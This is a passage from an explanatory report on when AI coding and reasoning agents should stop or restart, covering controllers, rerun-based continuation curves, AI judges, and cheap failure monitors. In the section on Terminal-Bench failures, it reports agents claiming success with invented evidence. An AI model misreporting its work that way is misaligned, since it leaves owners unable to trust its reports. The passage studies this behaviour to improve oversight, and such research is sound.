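The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer, and *γ* sets the penalty for length. For each question, the model wrote four pieces of reasoning, and training continued on the best-scoring one that led to the correct answer.

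Across three small models, this method produced 20% to 37% fewer tokens than two standard methods, at about the same accuracy. The savings were largest on easy questions. One model, Mistral 7B, used 125 tokens on average for questions that needed reasoning and 32 for questions that didn't.

These models learned a habit of reasoning briefly, but they did not estimate the value of each next step. The training reward also required the correct answer, which nobody has during a real run. The logarithmic penalty on tokens differs from a real bill, because going from 50 tokens to 100 adds the same penalty as going from 5,000 to 10,000. The reward therefore does little to discourage very long reasoning. De Sabbata and colleagues chose this penalty because it made training more stable than a fixed penalty per token.

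### A controller for long runs

*Thinking Before Thinking*, a paper published by Meta in September 2026, applies the same idea to agents without any training. A controller directs the run, and separate workers do the task itself. A worker is a single model call on reasoning problems and a complete coding agent on programming tasks. The controller works in cycles of four stages:

- Assess updates a short account of what the run has established.
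- Propose lists possible next steps, without seeing how much budget is left.
- Evaluate weighs each step's expected gain against its cost and the remaining budget, then picks some or decides to stop.
- Dispatch writes the workers' instructions and chooses which earlier results each worker receives.

The Evaluate stage comes closest to estimating the value of computation. But it uses a prompted model to rate value as high, medium or low, without giving probabilities or measuring benefits and drawbacks in a common unit.

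The comparison agent used the same workers and could take the same actions, but it made each decision in a single call that included the whole history. Both agents could make up to 100 model calls per reasoning problem and 1,200 on ProgramBench, where the task is to rebuild a program by observing how it behaves. The controller's own calls counted toward the limit. The table gives percentage scores, first for the comparison agent (direct control) and then for the four-stage controller.

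| Model | Olympiad proofs | ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | LongCoT-mini (long reasoning) | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 → 91.3 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 53.5 → 62.7 | 46.9 → 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 63.7 → 71.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.0 → 80.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 | 65.3 → 66.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons, although some differences were small and the set of proofs has only 30 problems. The experiment changed the stages, the short account and the access to stored results at the same time, so we can't tell how much the Evaluate stage contributed.

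On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, direct control stopped after about 18% of its 1,200-call limit, while the controller used roughly 89% to 101% across the three models. The controller could slightly exceed the limit because workers were allowed to finish. The gain of 7.8 points therefore took about five times as many calls. Direct control may have stopped too early, as the one-step rule does, but making more calls didn't help it much with Opus 4.8. When the limit rose from 400 to 1,200, it roughly doubled its calls, from 376 to 768, and its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%.

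The controller's instructions help explain how many calls it uses. On ProgramBench, it is instructed to continue while budget remains if another worker would improve the result at all. That is sensible on a benchmark, where unused calls have no value. Someone who pays for each call needs a stricter rule. With GPT-5.5, raising the limit from 400 to 1,200 calls increased the controller's score from 64.1% to 71.5%, or about one point for every 110 calls added to the limit. Whether that is worth it depends on the price of a call and the value of a point, which the experiment did not measure.

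The controller was often better than the workers at recognizing good answers. On the proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 88% of the time, while the workers' own confidence ratings did so 55% of the time. But more checking sometimes made results worse. On chess problems, the controller did worse than direct control, and a preliminary look at the runs suggested it had reconsidered answers that were already correct.

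### The cost of deciding

Each cycle of the controller takes at least four calls before any worker starts. On the reasoning benchmarks, where a worker is a single call, control takes up 80% of the calls in a cycle with one worker and 40% in a cycle with six. This overhead matters most when the budget is small. On ProgramBench with Opus 4.8 and a limit of 400 calls, the controller scored 56.6%, compared with 62.7% for direct control.

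If deciding what to do next takes a lot of time or computation, one should also decide whether that decision is worth making, and so on without end. The statistician I. J. Good called reasoning that takes into account the resources it uses "rationality of type II", as Greenwald and Zilberstein (2003) recall in *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning*. His definition sets the right goal but doesn't specify where the regress should stop.

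Working out when to stop also takes time. Horvitz and Breese use a formula that keeps this time small and constant, so they don't have to work out how long to spend on it. Adding this time to the total lowers the net value but doesn't change the best stopping time. In their example, working out when to stop takes 0.01 seconds and the work itself takes about 9 seconds, so the loss is negligible.

Another way is to do the planning once and reuse the result. In the practice-problem example, the best plan gains about 900 tokens over the one-step rule. If finding that plan takes 5,000 tokens, it isn't worthwhile for a single decision, but it is for a hundred similar ones. Hansen and Zilberstein's table spreads the planning computation over many decisions in the same way. Each check on the run may still use resources, and *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving*, an earlier paper, already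 includes this overhead in its method for choosing how to monitor a program.

Callaway and colleagues tested whether such planning is worth the time it takes. In their invented emergency, an official has 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado, and each weather simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing which city to simulate next took a few milliseconds. Even when they rounded this up to 3.6 seconds, it reduced the number of simulations the official could run by at most one. Choosing carefully led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities. In further tests, it still helped as long as running a simulation took substantially longer than choosing one.

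An agent's controller often fails this condition because it uses the same kind of model call as the work it controls. Four controller calls add little to a coding worker's dozens, but they add a lot to a single call. The remedy that takes the least compute is to decide less often. Suppose a check uses 2k tokens and has a one-in-ten chance of finding that a run is hopeless, which would save 30k. It saves 3k on average, which is more than it uses. If a second check soon afterwards has only a one-in-fifty chance of finding anything new, it would save 600 tokens on average and should wait.

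## How a run can be lost while it still looks healthy

A check on a run is only useful if it separates lost runs from those that will still succeed. Two thirds of agent A's runs that are unfinished at 20k tokens will still succeed. If we could identify the other third at that point and restart only those, a solution would take 63k tokens on average instead of 80k. Identifying them would not help with agent B, because every unfinished run should be restarted at 20k anyway.

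Experiments from 2026 show when real runs lose their chances, and how little of this is visible in the transcript.

### Measuring the continuation value

In October 2026, Shen and colleagues measured continuation values directly. They took a recorded failed run, restored its files to their state at a given step, gave the agent the history up to that step, and let it continue for the steps it had left. They repeated this several times from the same step and used the share of continuations that passed the hidden tests to estimate the continuation value. Estimates from many steps form a curve that starts at the agent's success rate on the task and ends at zero.

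To rebuild a state, they reran the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment. After each command, they compared the output and the changed files with the recording and dropped the run at the first mismatch. This worked for 70 of 94 runs. The others printed values that change every time, such as random tokens.

The main agent used Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, and had 100 steps per run. It solved 77 of the 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks in all eight of its runs and 28 in none. Shen and colleagues drew curves only for the 21 tasks with two to six successes, where a run has a real chance of success to lose. Those tasks produced 84 of the agent's 380 failures, while the 28 unsolved tasks produced 224. So the curves describe a minority of failures, and most of the rest came from tasks where the agent had little chance of success to lose.

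For each of 47 failed runs, the procedure was as follows:

- Run eight continuations from the start, from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that.
- Where the success rate falls by at least 0.25 between two neighboring points, test the midpoint, and repeat until the drop lies between two consecutive steps.
- Increase the number of continuations on both sides of the largest drop to 32.
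- Find the *point of no return*, the earliest step at which the continuation value is below 0.15 with 95% confidence.

Each curve took an average of 331 continuations, including about 55 that tested AI judges' scores. That is too many to generate during a live run, but the curves provide a standard for testing signals that need less computation.

A step counts as the point of no return if 24 continuations from it all fail. If the true chance of success were 15%, that would happen only about 2% of the time. All 47 runs had such a point, but the name is too strong, because success after it is unlikely rather than impossible. In one run on Sphinx, a documentation tool, the point of no return was step 76, yet all eight continuations from step 96 succeeded. The recorded run had apparently recovered before it reached the 100-step limit. Two other runs had their point of no return at step 0, before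 the agent had done anything, which shows only that the agent was weak at those tasks.

The method passed its main checks. In all five runs tested, continuations from step 0 succeeded about as often as the original runs of the task. Repeating the measurement at 30 points usually gave the same result, and the largest difference, 0.38, was within the noise expected from eight samples.

The shrinking budget affects the curves, because 31% of continuations ran out of steps. When Shen and colleagues gave ten of the runs a full 100 steps from every point, the largest drop came later in four of them. Some late drops therefore reflect too few remaining steps rather than a bad decision, but both matter equally to someone deciding whether to continue.

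### Where the runs lost their chances

The largest drop came a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. The action at that step was usually a read, such as opening or searching a file, but 75% of all steps were reads. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the drop.

One run dealt with a spacing bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library. The agent confirmed the bug and, at step 5, read the class that contained it. Nine of 32 continuations from that step succeeded. At step 6, the agent decided that a different class must handle the spacing and searched for it. None of the 32 continuations from step 6 succeeded. The agent had settled on a wrong explanation, though the search itself was harmless. It made its first edit at step 23, and the first error message or failed test after an edit appeared at step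 31.

In 24 of the 47 runs, the point of no return came before the first failure signal, and in another 7 no signal ever appeared. Anyone who waits for a test to fail will often restart too late. On these tasks, a fresh run that replaced a failed one at step 10 had a 37% chance of success, but at step 50 the chance was only about 2%, because too few steps remained.

Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if a single drop accounts for at least half of the total loss, and erosion otherwise. By this definition, 17 failures were cliffs and 30 were erosion. In one case of erosion, on the algebra library SymPy, six of eight continuations succeeded from step 5. At step 7, the agent began to think that a function called cancel was producing invalid numbers. It pursued this idea for twenty steps while its chances of success fell, and passed the point of no return at step 28. It applied the resulting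 fix at step 34.

A run's chances of success can also recover. In one Django run, two of eight continuations from step 60 succeeded, as did all eight from step 70, although the run itself eventually failed. So a watcher needs to estimate the run's current chances. Finding a mistake is not enough, because the agent may still correct it, and a gradual failure may contain no single mistake that matters much.

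### What judges mark as the first mistake

A common way to diagnose a failed run is to read the transcript and mark where it went wrong. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on investment-banking work, has an AI model find the earliest step that was clearly wrong. *AgentRx* (2026) has human annotators mark the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover.

Shen and colleagues tested such marks against their curves. They gave four OpenAI models the 47 failed runs and 10 successful ones, without saying which had failed, and asked for the earliest mistake in each run, if there was one. Claude Opus 5.5 and a human software engineer, working from static pages, marked 30 of the failed runs and the same 10 successful ones.

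| Judge | Found no mistake in a failed run | Marked a mistake in a successful run | Marks where the continuation value did not fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 47 | 4 of 10 | 21 of 36 |
| OpenAI o3 | 13 of 47 | 3 of 10 | 26 of 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 12 tested |
| Human engineer | 7 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 tested |

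Only 7 of the 188 answers from the four main judges matched the step with the largest drop. That comparison is harsh, because the largest drop is hard to locate. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure found the right step 28% of the time.

The direct tests are better evidence. The four judges marked 95 different steps, and Shen and colleagues ran at least 16 continuations from just before and just after each one. The success rate did not fall at 64 of these steps, fell by less than 0.2 at 27, and fell by 0.2 or more at 4. Sixteen continuations are too few to rule out small drops, but they show that the judges seldom marked steps where the success rate fell sharply.

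The judges tended to mark the step where the agent stated a wrong idea in full or acted on it. In the Matplotlib run, three judges chose step 17, where the agent first spelled out its wrong diagnosis, and the fourth, o3, chose step 49, where a test run passed. In a run on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, none of the four found a mistake, although the agent's chances of success had fallen to about zero by step 19.

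Claude and the human engineer rarely flagged successful runs, but they were no better at marking when a failing run's chance of success dropped. A judge that raises few false alarms may still be bad at identifying that point.

### What restarting at the right moment would gain

For the tasks behind the 47 curves, Shen and colleagues then calculated what restarting at different moments would achieve in the remaining steps. The *restart point* is the first step at which the restart value exceeds the continuation value by at least 0.1, and 30 of the 47 runs had one.

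| When to restart | Success on failed runs | Success on all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.44 |
| At the restart point | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| At the largest drop | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| At the point of no return | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| At GPT-6.1 Sol's mark | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| At GPT-6 Astra's mark | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| At GPT-5.5's mark | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| At o3's mark | 0.12 | 0.41 |

The increase from 0.44 to 0.57 is a best case. Shen and colleagues had curves only for failed runs, so they assumed that a policy based on the curves would never restart a run that was going to succeed. The judges' policies lose successes whenever they flag a successful run.

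On failed runs alone, restarting at the point the GPT-6 judges mark does slightly better than restarting at the measured restart point. Those judges fall behind overall because they also stop runs that would have succeeded. Recognizing which runs to leave alone therefore matters at least as much as knowing when to restart the others. Older judges also mark failed runs so late that a fresh run has few steps left. Excluding the 18 runs that hit the step limit raises the best-case gain from 0.13 to 0.17, and the judges' results then range from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.01.

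The researchers also tested real restarts, with eight fresh runs for each of the 30 restart points. These succeeded 39% of the time, compared with a predicted 45% and an estimated 26% for continuing. But 13 of the restart points were at step 0, where restarting and continuing are the same. They counted as restart points only because the original eight runs had, by chance, succeeded more often than the continuations from the start.

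| Restart points | Continuing (estimate) | Restarting (predicted) | Restarting (achieved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 at step 0 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 17 at later steps | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| All 30 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

At the 17 later points, restarting nearly doubled the success rate. The true advantage is probably somewhat smaller, because the procedure selected points where the estimated success rate for continuing was low, and nobody re-estimated it. In the clearest case, the scikit-learn run in which no judge found a mistake, seven of eight fresh runs succeeded.

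The judges performed similarly on a second agent, built on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. This agent solved 34% of its runs. Shen and colleagues measured 60 of its failures, 20 sudden and 40 gradual, and found that the largest drop came at a median of 27% of the way through the run. The GPT-6 judges flagged all ten of its successful runs.

Restarting gained less for this agent, 0.05 at the restart point, because a fresh run seldom finished in the remaining steps. These restart figures are also less reliable, because more than half of the continuations ran out of steps, which failed one of the study's checks, and because the largest drop came later in all ten runs tested with a full budget.

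Both agents come from one model family and use the same simple agent program on the same benchmark. The four main judges also come from a single company. The early drops may be typical of coding agents that read a lot before they edit, and the curves could be quite different for other kinds of work.

### Runs that reach the right code and then damage it

Nine of the second agent's 60 failures had their largest drop at the last step, when the agent submitted its work or ran out of steps. A run can therefore have a good chance of success until almost the end. The agent can even reach a correct answer and then lose it.

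In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied seven models working in SWE-agent, a program for coding agents. On SWE-bench Verified, they found 914 failures in which the agent edited at least half of the right functions but submitted a wrong patch. They classified 39.7% of these as coherence collapse, where the agent reached the right code and then abandoned or spoiled its own work.

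That percentage combines two problems. In 266 runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times without settling on a fix. Many of these runs may never have contained correct code. In the other 97, the agent wrote a fix whose wording largely overlapped with the reference fix, then damaged it, typically about six steps later. This overlap does not guarantee that the code worked. In 25 of the 97, the overlap was nearly complete, and in 5 the fix was identical apart from spacing, and all 5 of those passed the hidden tests.

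In one run, an agent was working on a Django bug in which a length check ran even when no maximum length was set. It wrote the exact fix at step 34. Fourteen steps later, it tried to make the same change again, but replaced a larger block and deleted a neighboring line that the program needed. The patch it submitted contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

Repeated, unsuccessful editing accounted for 10.5% of the failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% in the longest, perhaps because the repeated edits themselves make a run long. The share of near-correct fixes that the agent later damaged stayed at about 10% to 11% in every quarter, so short runs are no safer from this kind of damage.

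At step 34 of the Django run, the best choice was to hand in the patch, because neither continuing nor restarting could have improved on it. Someone who saves and tests a copy of the work after each edit can still hand in that patch after the agent has spoiled its files. Kim and colleagues estimate that such a method could recover at most 30 of the 97 damaged fixes. They also warn that testing after every edit could multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40. Anyone without the hidden tests would also need good tests of their own.

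### From the first error to the first visible sign

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. The runs came from seven models in three agent programs. An AI model drafted labels for each run, and two people checked them against the full transcript and decided the final ones. They marked three moments:

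- the decisive error, at a median of step 7
- *lock-in*, after which the agent never got back on course, at a median of step 12
- the first visible sign of failure, at a median of step 16.

The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error came about a quarter of the way through, roughly where the measured curves had their largest drop. In 39% of runs, lock-in came at the same step as the error, leaving no time to correct it, while in 20% the agent had more than ten steps to do so.

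In one run, an agent using GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first visible sign of the mistake was an error at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository.

The annotators placed lock-in at step 6, but the agent might still have moved the files later. Zhao and colleagues define lock-in by what the agent did afterwards, so every failed run has a lock-in step, even if another continuation would have succeeded. The annotators usually agreed, but they had started from the same draft, and agreement does not show that a run could not have recovered. Shen and colleagues' results are a reason to treat the exact steps with caution. Most of the models are from 2025, so current agents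 may take longer to go wrong.

The errors resemble the wrong explanations in the coding runs. In 58% of failures, the agent already had the information it needed, or could easily have checked it, but ignored or misread it. Acting on an unchecked assumption was the most common cause, at 31%.

After lock-in, most agents remained busy.

| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median further steps |
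|---|---|---|---|
| Stops soon | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem and repeating a failed approach were the two activities that used the most steps, and both can look like persistence. Watching only for errors would not identify them, because 71% of successful runs also contained at least one error that the agent corrected.

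How an agent reacts to an error may be more informative. Among successful runs, 92% responded to at least one error signal, compared with 37% of failed runs before lock-in. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and failed attempts took 12. An agent that ignores an error or spends a long time on one repair may therefore deserve attention. These figures don't justify a fixed limit of five steps, since half of the successful recoveries took at least that long. The section "Signals that a run is failing" discusses whether a program can recognize such patterns early enough.

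An agent's own report is poor evidence that a run is healthy. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success using invented results, usually starting at or after lock-in. The owner should therefore check the work independently before accepting it, especially late in a run that has been in trouble.

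## Signals that a run is failing

Hundreds of reruns are impractical during a live run, so deciding when to stop requires a signal that takes less computation. A *failure monitor* is a program that scores a prefix by how likely the run is to fail. Monitors use different inputs, from the number of steps so far to the numbers inside the model. They also differ in how they turn a score into a decision, which matters as much as the score.

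### Restarts that respond to the search

Solvers had such monitors long before agents did. In *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems* (2013, first presented in 2001), Horvitz, Ruan and colleagues recorded how two backtracking solvers behaved during the first 1,000 choices of a run and used these records to predict whether the run would last longer than the median.

One test used 5,000 runs on a single partly filled Latin square with 34 rows. The predictions were right for 96.3% of the test runs, compared with about half by guessing. Every run worked on the same problem, so this accuracy had to come from differences in how the runs were going, not the problem's difficulty. The most useful measurements included the depth of the search and how evenly the empty cells were spread across rows and columns. With a general-purpose solver, which recorded little specific to Latin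 squares, accuracy was only 60.3%.

*Dynamic Restart Policies* (Kautz, Horvitz and colleagues, 2002) uses such predictions to decide when to restart. Its policy updates the expected remaining time from observations made during the run, so it can restart an unlucky run early and let a promising one continue. *Restart Policies with Dependence among Runs* (Ruan, Horvitz and Kautz, 2002) also drops the assumption that runs are independent, since each failed run is evidence that the problem is hard.

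Prediction and restarting can interfere with each other. Haim and Walsh (2009) found in *Online Estimation of SAT Solving Runtime* that short early runs leave little to observe before a forecast is due. Runtime was also harder to forecast for problems that have a solution, because the search can end abruptly when it finds one. Both difficulties apply to agents.

The solver Glucose, by Gilles Audemard and Laurent Simon, restarts on a much simpler signal. When it reaches a contradiction, it works out a clause, a new constraint that rules out the combination of choices responsible. It scores each clause by the number of separate choices that the clause's variables depend on. Clauses with low scores tend to be useful more often. Glucose restarts when

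0.8 × (average score of the last 50 clauses) > average score of all clauses so far.

If the average score of all learned clauses is 8, Glucose restarts once the last 50 average more than 10. A second rule delays restarts when a solution may be near. If the number of variables with a value is more than 1.4 times its average over the last 5,000 contradictions, Glucose empties its list of recent scores and must learn 50 more clauses before it can restart.

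Glucose can tolerate false alarms because it keeps its learned clauses after a restart. An agent that restarts cold keeps nothing from its earlier run, so a monitor for agents must raise fewer false alarms.

### Length and repetition

The simplest monitor for an agent counts steps. Wang and colleagues tested one on four agents working on SWE-bench Verified, and chose the threshold so that it would stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. It saved 10.0% to 12.0% of all tokens. Length is a late signal, because the monitor can flag a run only after it has become unusually long.

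A step limit can still be worth having. In *AgentStop*, Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on a laptop with a limit of 100 steps. None of its 500 runs produced a correct patch after step 60, so a limit of 60 would not have prevented any successes. When they evaluated their monitor, they excluded everything after step 60 so that its measured savings would not include those a step limit could provide.

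Repetition is another visible sign. Pham and colleagues measure it as the length of the longest token sequence shared by two neighboring steps, divided by the length of the earlier step. If a 200-token step shares a 180-token sequence with the next, the overlap is 0.9. But an agent that sensibly reruns the same test after every edit also scores high, and an agent that keeps rewording the same wrong idea scores low.

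Counting loops adds little if a monitor already has the text of the recent steps. Wang and colleagues gave their monitor a summary of each run, including how often the agent had looped or backtracked. The monitor caught fewer failing runs with the summary than without it in seven of ten comparisons.

### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and low probabilities may indicate that the agent is unsure what to do. AgentStop, a monitor by Pham and colleagues, uses the ten lowest token probabilities from each step, the length of the output, and the overlap between steps. A set of small decision trees estimates the run's chance of success from these numbers. AgentStop checks each run once, and it has a separate set of trees for each step at which it could check.

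AgentStop's check uses less than 0.01 milliwatt-hours of energy, compared with about 3,000 for a failed coding run. But its predictions are weak. Given one failed and one successful run, it rated the failed one as more likely to fail 60% to 70% of the time (an AUC of 0.6 to 0.7), where chance gives 50%.

Pham and colleagues count as wasted the energy used by failed runs, including runs that would have succeeded if the monitor hadn't stopped them. On SWE-bench Verified, a check at step 5 cut this waste by up to 18% to 19% while losing less than 5% of the successes. On two sets of web questions, the reduction was 20% to 25%. Some thresholds increased the waste because the monitor stopped too many runs that would have succeeded. With a smaller model of 1.7 billion parameters, the monitor's scores were no better than chance.

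The coding agent in that study solved only 18.8% of its tasks. Wang and colleagues adapted AgentStop to check at every step and tested it on stronger agents. At a 5% false-abort target, it saved 12.5% of tokens for one agent, compared with 11.4% using step count alone. The difference was even smaller for two other agents. For these agents, then, token probabilities added little to the step count, and many hosted models don't provide them.

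### The agent's own forecast

A monitor can also ask the agent how much more budget it needs. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recording complete runs by five models, then showing each model its own run up to each turn. Each time, the model had to give a range for the budget it still needed or answer "impossible". The tasks were Sokoban puzzles, web search questions, software issues from SWE-bench and a simulated warehouse business.

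Stopping at the first forecast of "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. Lin and colleagues estimate the loss of successful runs at 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The token savings don't account for the tokens needed for the forecasts, each of which requires the model to process the history again.

The savings varied by task. They were 42% to 91% on the warehouse task, but the experimenters had set half of the targets or budgets so that the recorded run would miss them. Four of the five models saved almost nothing on search questions, where most runs were too short. On SWE-bench, the savings ranged from 7% to 51%, with no false alarms in the 512 sampled prefixes for each model. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but a live monitor would check many prefixes that the sample left out.

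The models' forecasts were too optimistic. On every task, each model underestimated the budget it still needed more often than it overestimated it. In failed runs, the models still rated success as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that rate fell sharply only in the last fifth. By then, little budget remains to save or to spend on a fresh run.

Training can improve the forecasts. A 7-billion-parameter model judged the feasibility of Sokoban positions correctly 25.5% of the time before training and about 90% afterwards. But in three tests on a task they hadn't been trained on, models scored only 17% to 36% of what they had scored on the training task.

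### Internal activations

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a simple formula that turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability, here that the run will fail. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained probes on three small open models in two simulated environments. In TextCraft the agent follows recipes to make an item, and in WebShop it looks for a product that matches a request. Each combination of model and environment had 800 runs of at most 20 rounds.

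The probes worked early. In TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, their AUC was 0.86 after one round, when a monitor limited to the agent's visible behavior was barely better than chance. In WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, their AUC rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third.

Ruan and colleagues then placed a check after each of the first six rounds and compared this with one check at the best round. The table gives the range of token savings across the six combinations.

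| Successful runs to keep | One check | Six checks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.8% to 40.1% | 24.7% to 60.2% |
| 95% | 1.1% to 25.8% | 13.6% to 45.0% |

Visible behavior gave a much weaker signal. In WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, a monitor that used token probabilities, output length and error messages saved 9.9% of tokens at the 95% target, while the probes saved 41.6%. Combining the two kinds of signal was no better than using the probes alone.

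These are the largest savings from any monitor in a realistic setting with a stated limit on lost successes, but the runs were short and the models small. In ALFWorld, a harder simulation of household tasks, the savings at the 95% target fell to 10.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B and to between 1% and 4% for Qwen3-1.7B. Probes also require access to the model's activations, which companies that sell hosted models usually don't provide.

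### Similar tasks from the past

*EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) builds a library of short summaries from successful runs on other software issues. For a new issue, EET retrieves the most similar summary, if any is similar enough. After each edit or test, the agent uses that summary to rate its confidence that the current patch is sufficient. If the rating is above a threshold, EET ends the run and submits the patch.

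For agents that write several patches and choose among them, EET adds a rating after each patch. A low rating is a sign of failure, and EET stops further attempts because the issue looks hopeless. A high rating also stops them, but because the patch looks good.

Across three agent programs and two models, EET cut costs by 19% to 55% and changed the share of issues solved by between −0.2 and +7.8 percentage points. Costs fell by 19% even for Mini-SWE-Agent, which writes a single patch, so the test for hopeless issues never applied to it. EET found a chance to stop early on only about 11% of issues. Much of the saving therefore probably came from the advice in the summaries and from ending work that was already complete.

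### A small trained monitor

FailFast, the monitor by Wang and colleagues, is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the text of the issue, the last eight steps of the run and the latest step that changed the code. It doesn't need token probabilities or activations, so it also works with hosted models.

Training used 11 runs on each of 350 tasks, and combined three sources of information:

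- whether the run eventually succeeded
- how many of the task's originally failing tests the code passed at that point, which the researchers found by replaying the agent's commands
- pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task at a similar stage, from which the monitor learned to score the successful one higher.

The final failure score combines the monitor's prediction of success, its estimate of test progress and the share of the step limit already used. Wang and colleagues trained the monitor on one agent, based on Qwen3.6-27B, and applied it to three others. The table gives the share of all tokens saved on 100 new tasks at a 5% false-abort target.

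| Agent's model | Length alone | AgentStop at every step | FailFast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 10.2% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.4% | 12.5% | 20.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.0% | 10.3% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.0% | not possible | 16.0% |

Much of FailFast's advantage over run length alone comes from acting sooner. On Qwen3.5-9B, both methods caught 34.7% of the failing runs, but FailFast saved nearly 50% more tokens. Its monitor used less than 1% as much computation as the agent, and a monitor with 4 billion parameters did no better.

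At a 15% false-abort target, the full version of FailFast caught 58.1% of failing runs. Without the recent steps it caught 44.9%, and length alone caught 40.7%. Much of FailFast's score may therefore reflect the issue and the step count. The section "Whether a signal reads the run or only the task" examines this possibility.

### Choosing a threshold

Using a score to decide when to stop a run requires a threshold, which is usually set by choosing what share of successful runs one is willing to lose. If that share is 5%, one scores every prefix of past successful runs, records each run's highest score, and sets the threshold so that only 5% of these maximums exceed it. With 200 successful runs, ten would trigger an alarm. The true false-alarm rate is uncertain by a few percentage points, because another sample of 200 runs would give a slightly different threshold.

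The stopping threshold must be based on the highest score in the whole run, because a threshold that rarely makes a mistake on one check can still stop many good runs over repeated checks. If each check has a 2% chance of stopping a run that would have succeeded, and errors at different checks are independent, then 50 checks would stop about 64% of such runs.

| Number of checks | Successful runs stopped |
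|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 64% |

For 50 independent checks to stop only 5% of successful runs in total, each check could stop only about 0.1% of them. In practice the checks' errors overlap, because a run that looks bad at one step usually still looks bad at the next. Ruan and colleagues give the extremes for two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs. If both checks would stop the same runs, 98% survive, and if they would stop different runs, 96% survive. Each check's error rate alone is not enough to determine which case applies.

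The false-abort rates in *BAGEN* have this problem because they are shares of prefixes. In the warehouse simulation, GPT-5.2 wrongly answered "impossible" at 176 prefixes, or 13.8%. Each run has at most 11 prefixes to check, so these false alarms affected at least 16 successful runs and possibly many more.

Requiring several alarms before stopping a run reduces the number of successful runs lost to false alarms. If a run gets ten checks, each with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, stopping at the first alarm ends 65% of the runs that would have succeeded. Requiring three alarms in total ends 7% of them, and requiring three in a row ends less than 1%. The real benefit is smaller because false alarms in the same run are not fully independent, and waiting for more alarms lets failing runs continue longer. FailFast stops a run after either a set total of alarms or a set number in a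 row, and Wang and colleagues searched for the rule that caught the most failing runs within the false-abort limit.

FailFast also ignores the first 20 steps, when its scores are unreliable. But in the reruns by Shen and colleagues, the largest loss typically came little more than a quarter of the way through a run, so waiting can delay a restart that is already justified. How long to wait depends on the signal. The probes in *Doomed from the Start* were often useful within two rounds, and the threshold search could turn off the check in any round where checking did more harm than good.

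A promise about lost successes also requires enough successful runs to test it on. Suppose a monitor stops none of *n* new successful runs. If it really kept only a share *r* of successes, the chance of that result would be *r*^*n*. For 95% confidence that the monitor keeps more than *r*, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *r*.

Showing that a monitor lets 98% of would-be successes continue takes at least 149 successful runs, however good the monitor is. Showing 99% takes at least 299, and an agent that succeeds a fifth of the time would need about 1,500 runs to produce that many.

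### A test that allows checking at every step

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, treat all the scores so far as accumulating evidence. At every step *t*, they compare how likely the sequence of scores would be in a failing run and in a successful one:

*M*ₜ = P(scores up to *t* | run fails) / P(scores up to *t* | run succeeds).

Suppose a monitor gives a red or green signal at each step. Failing runs produce red 30% of the time and successful runs 10%, independently at each step. The likelihood ratio *M* starts at 1. Each red signal multiplies it by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each green one by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. To limit false aborts to 5% of successful runs, the run stops when *M* reaches 1/0.05 = 20. Three reds at the start bring *M* to 27 and stop the run. If three greens come first, the same three reds bring *M* to only about 13, and the run continues.

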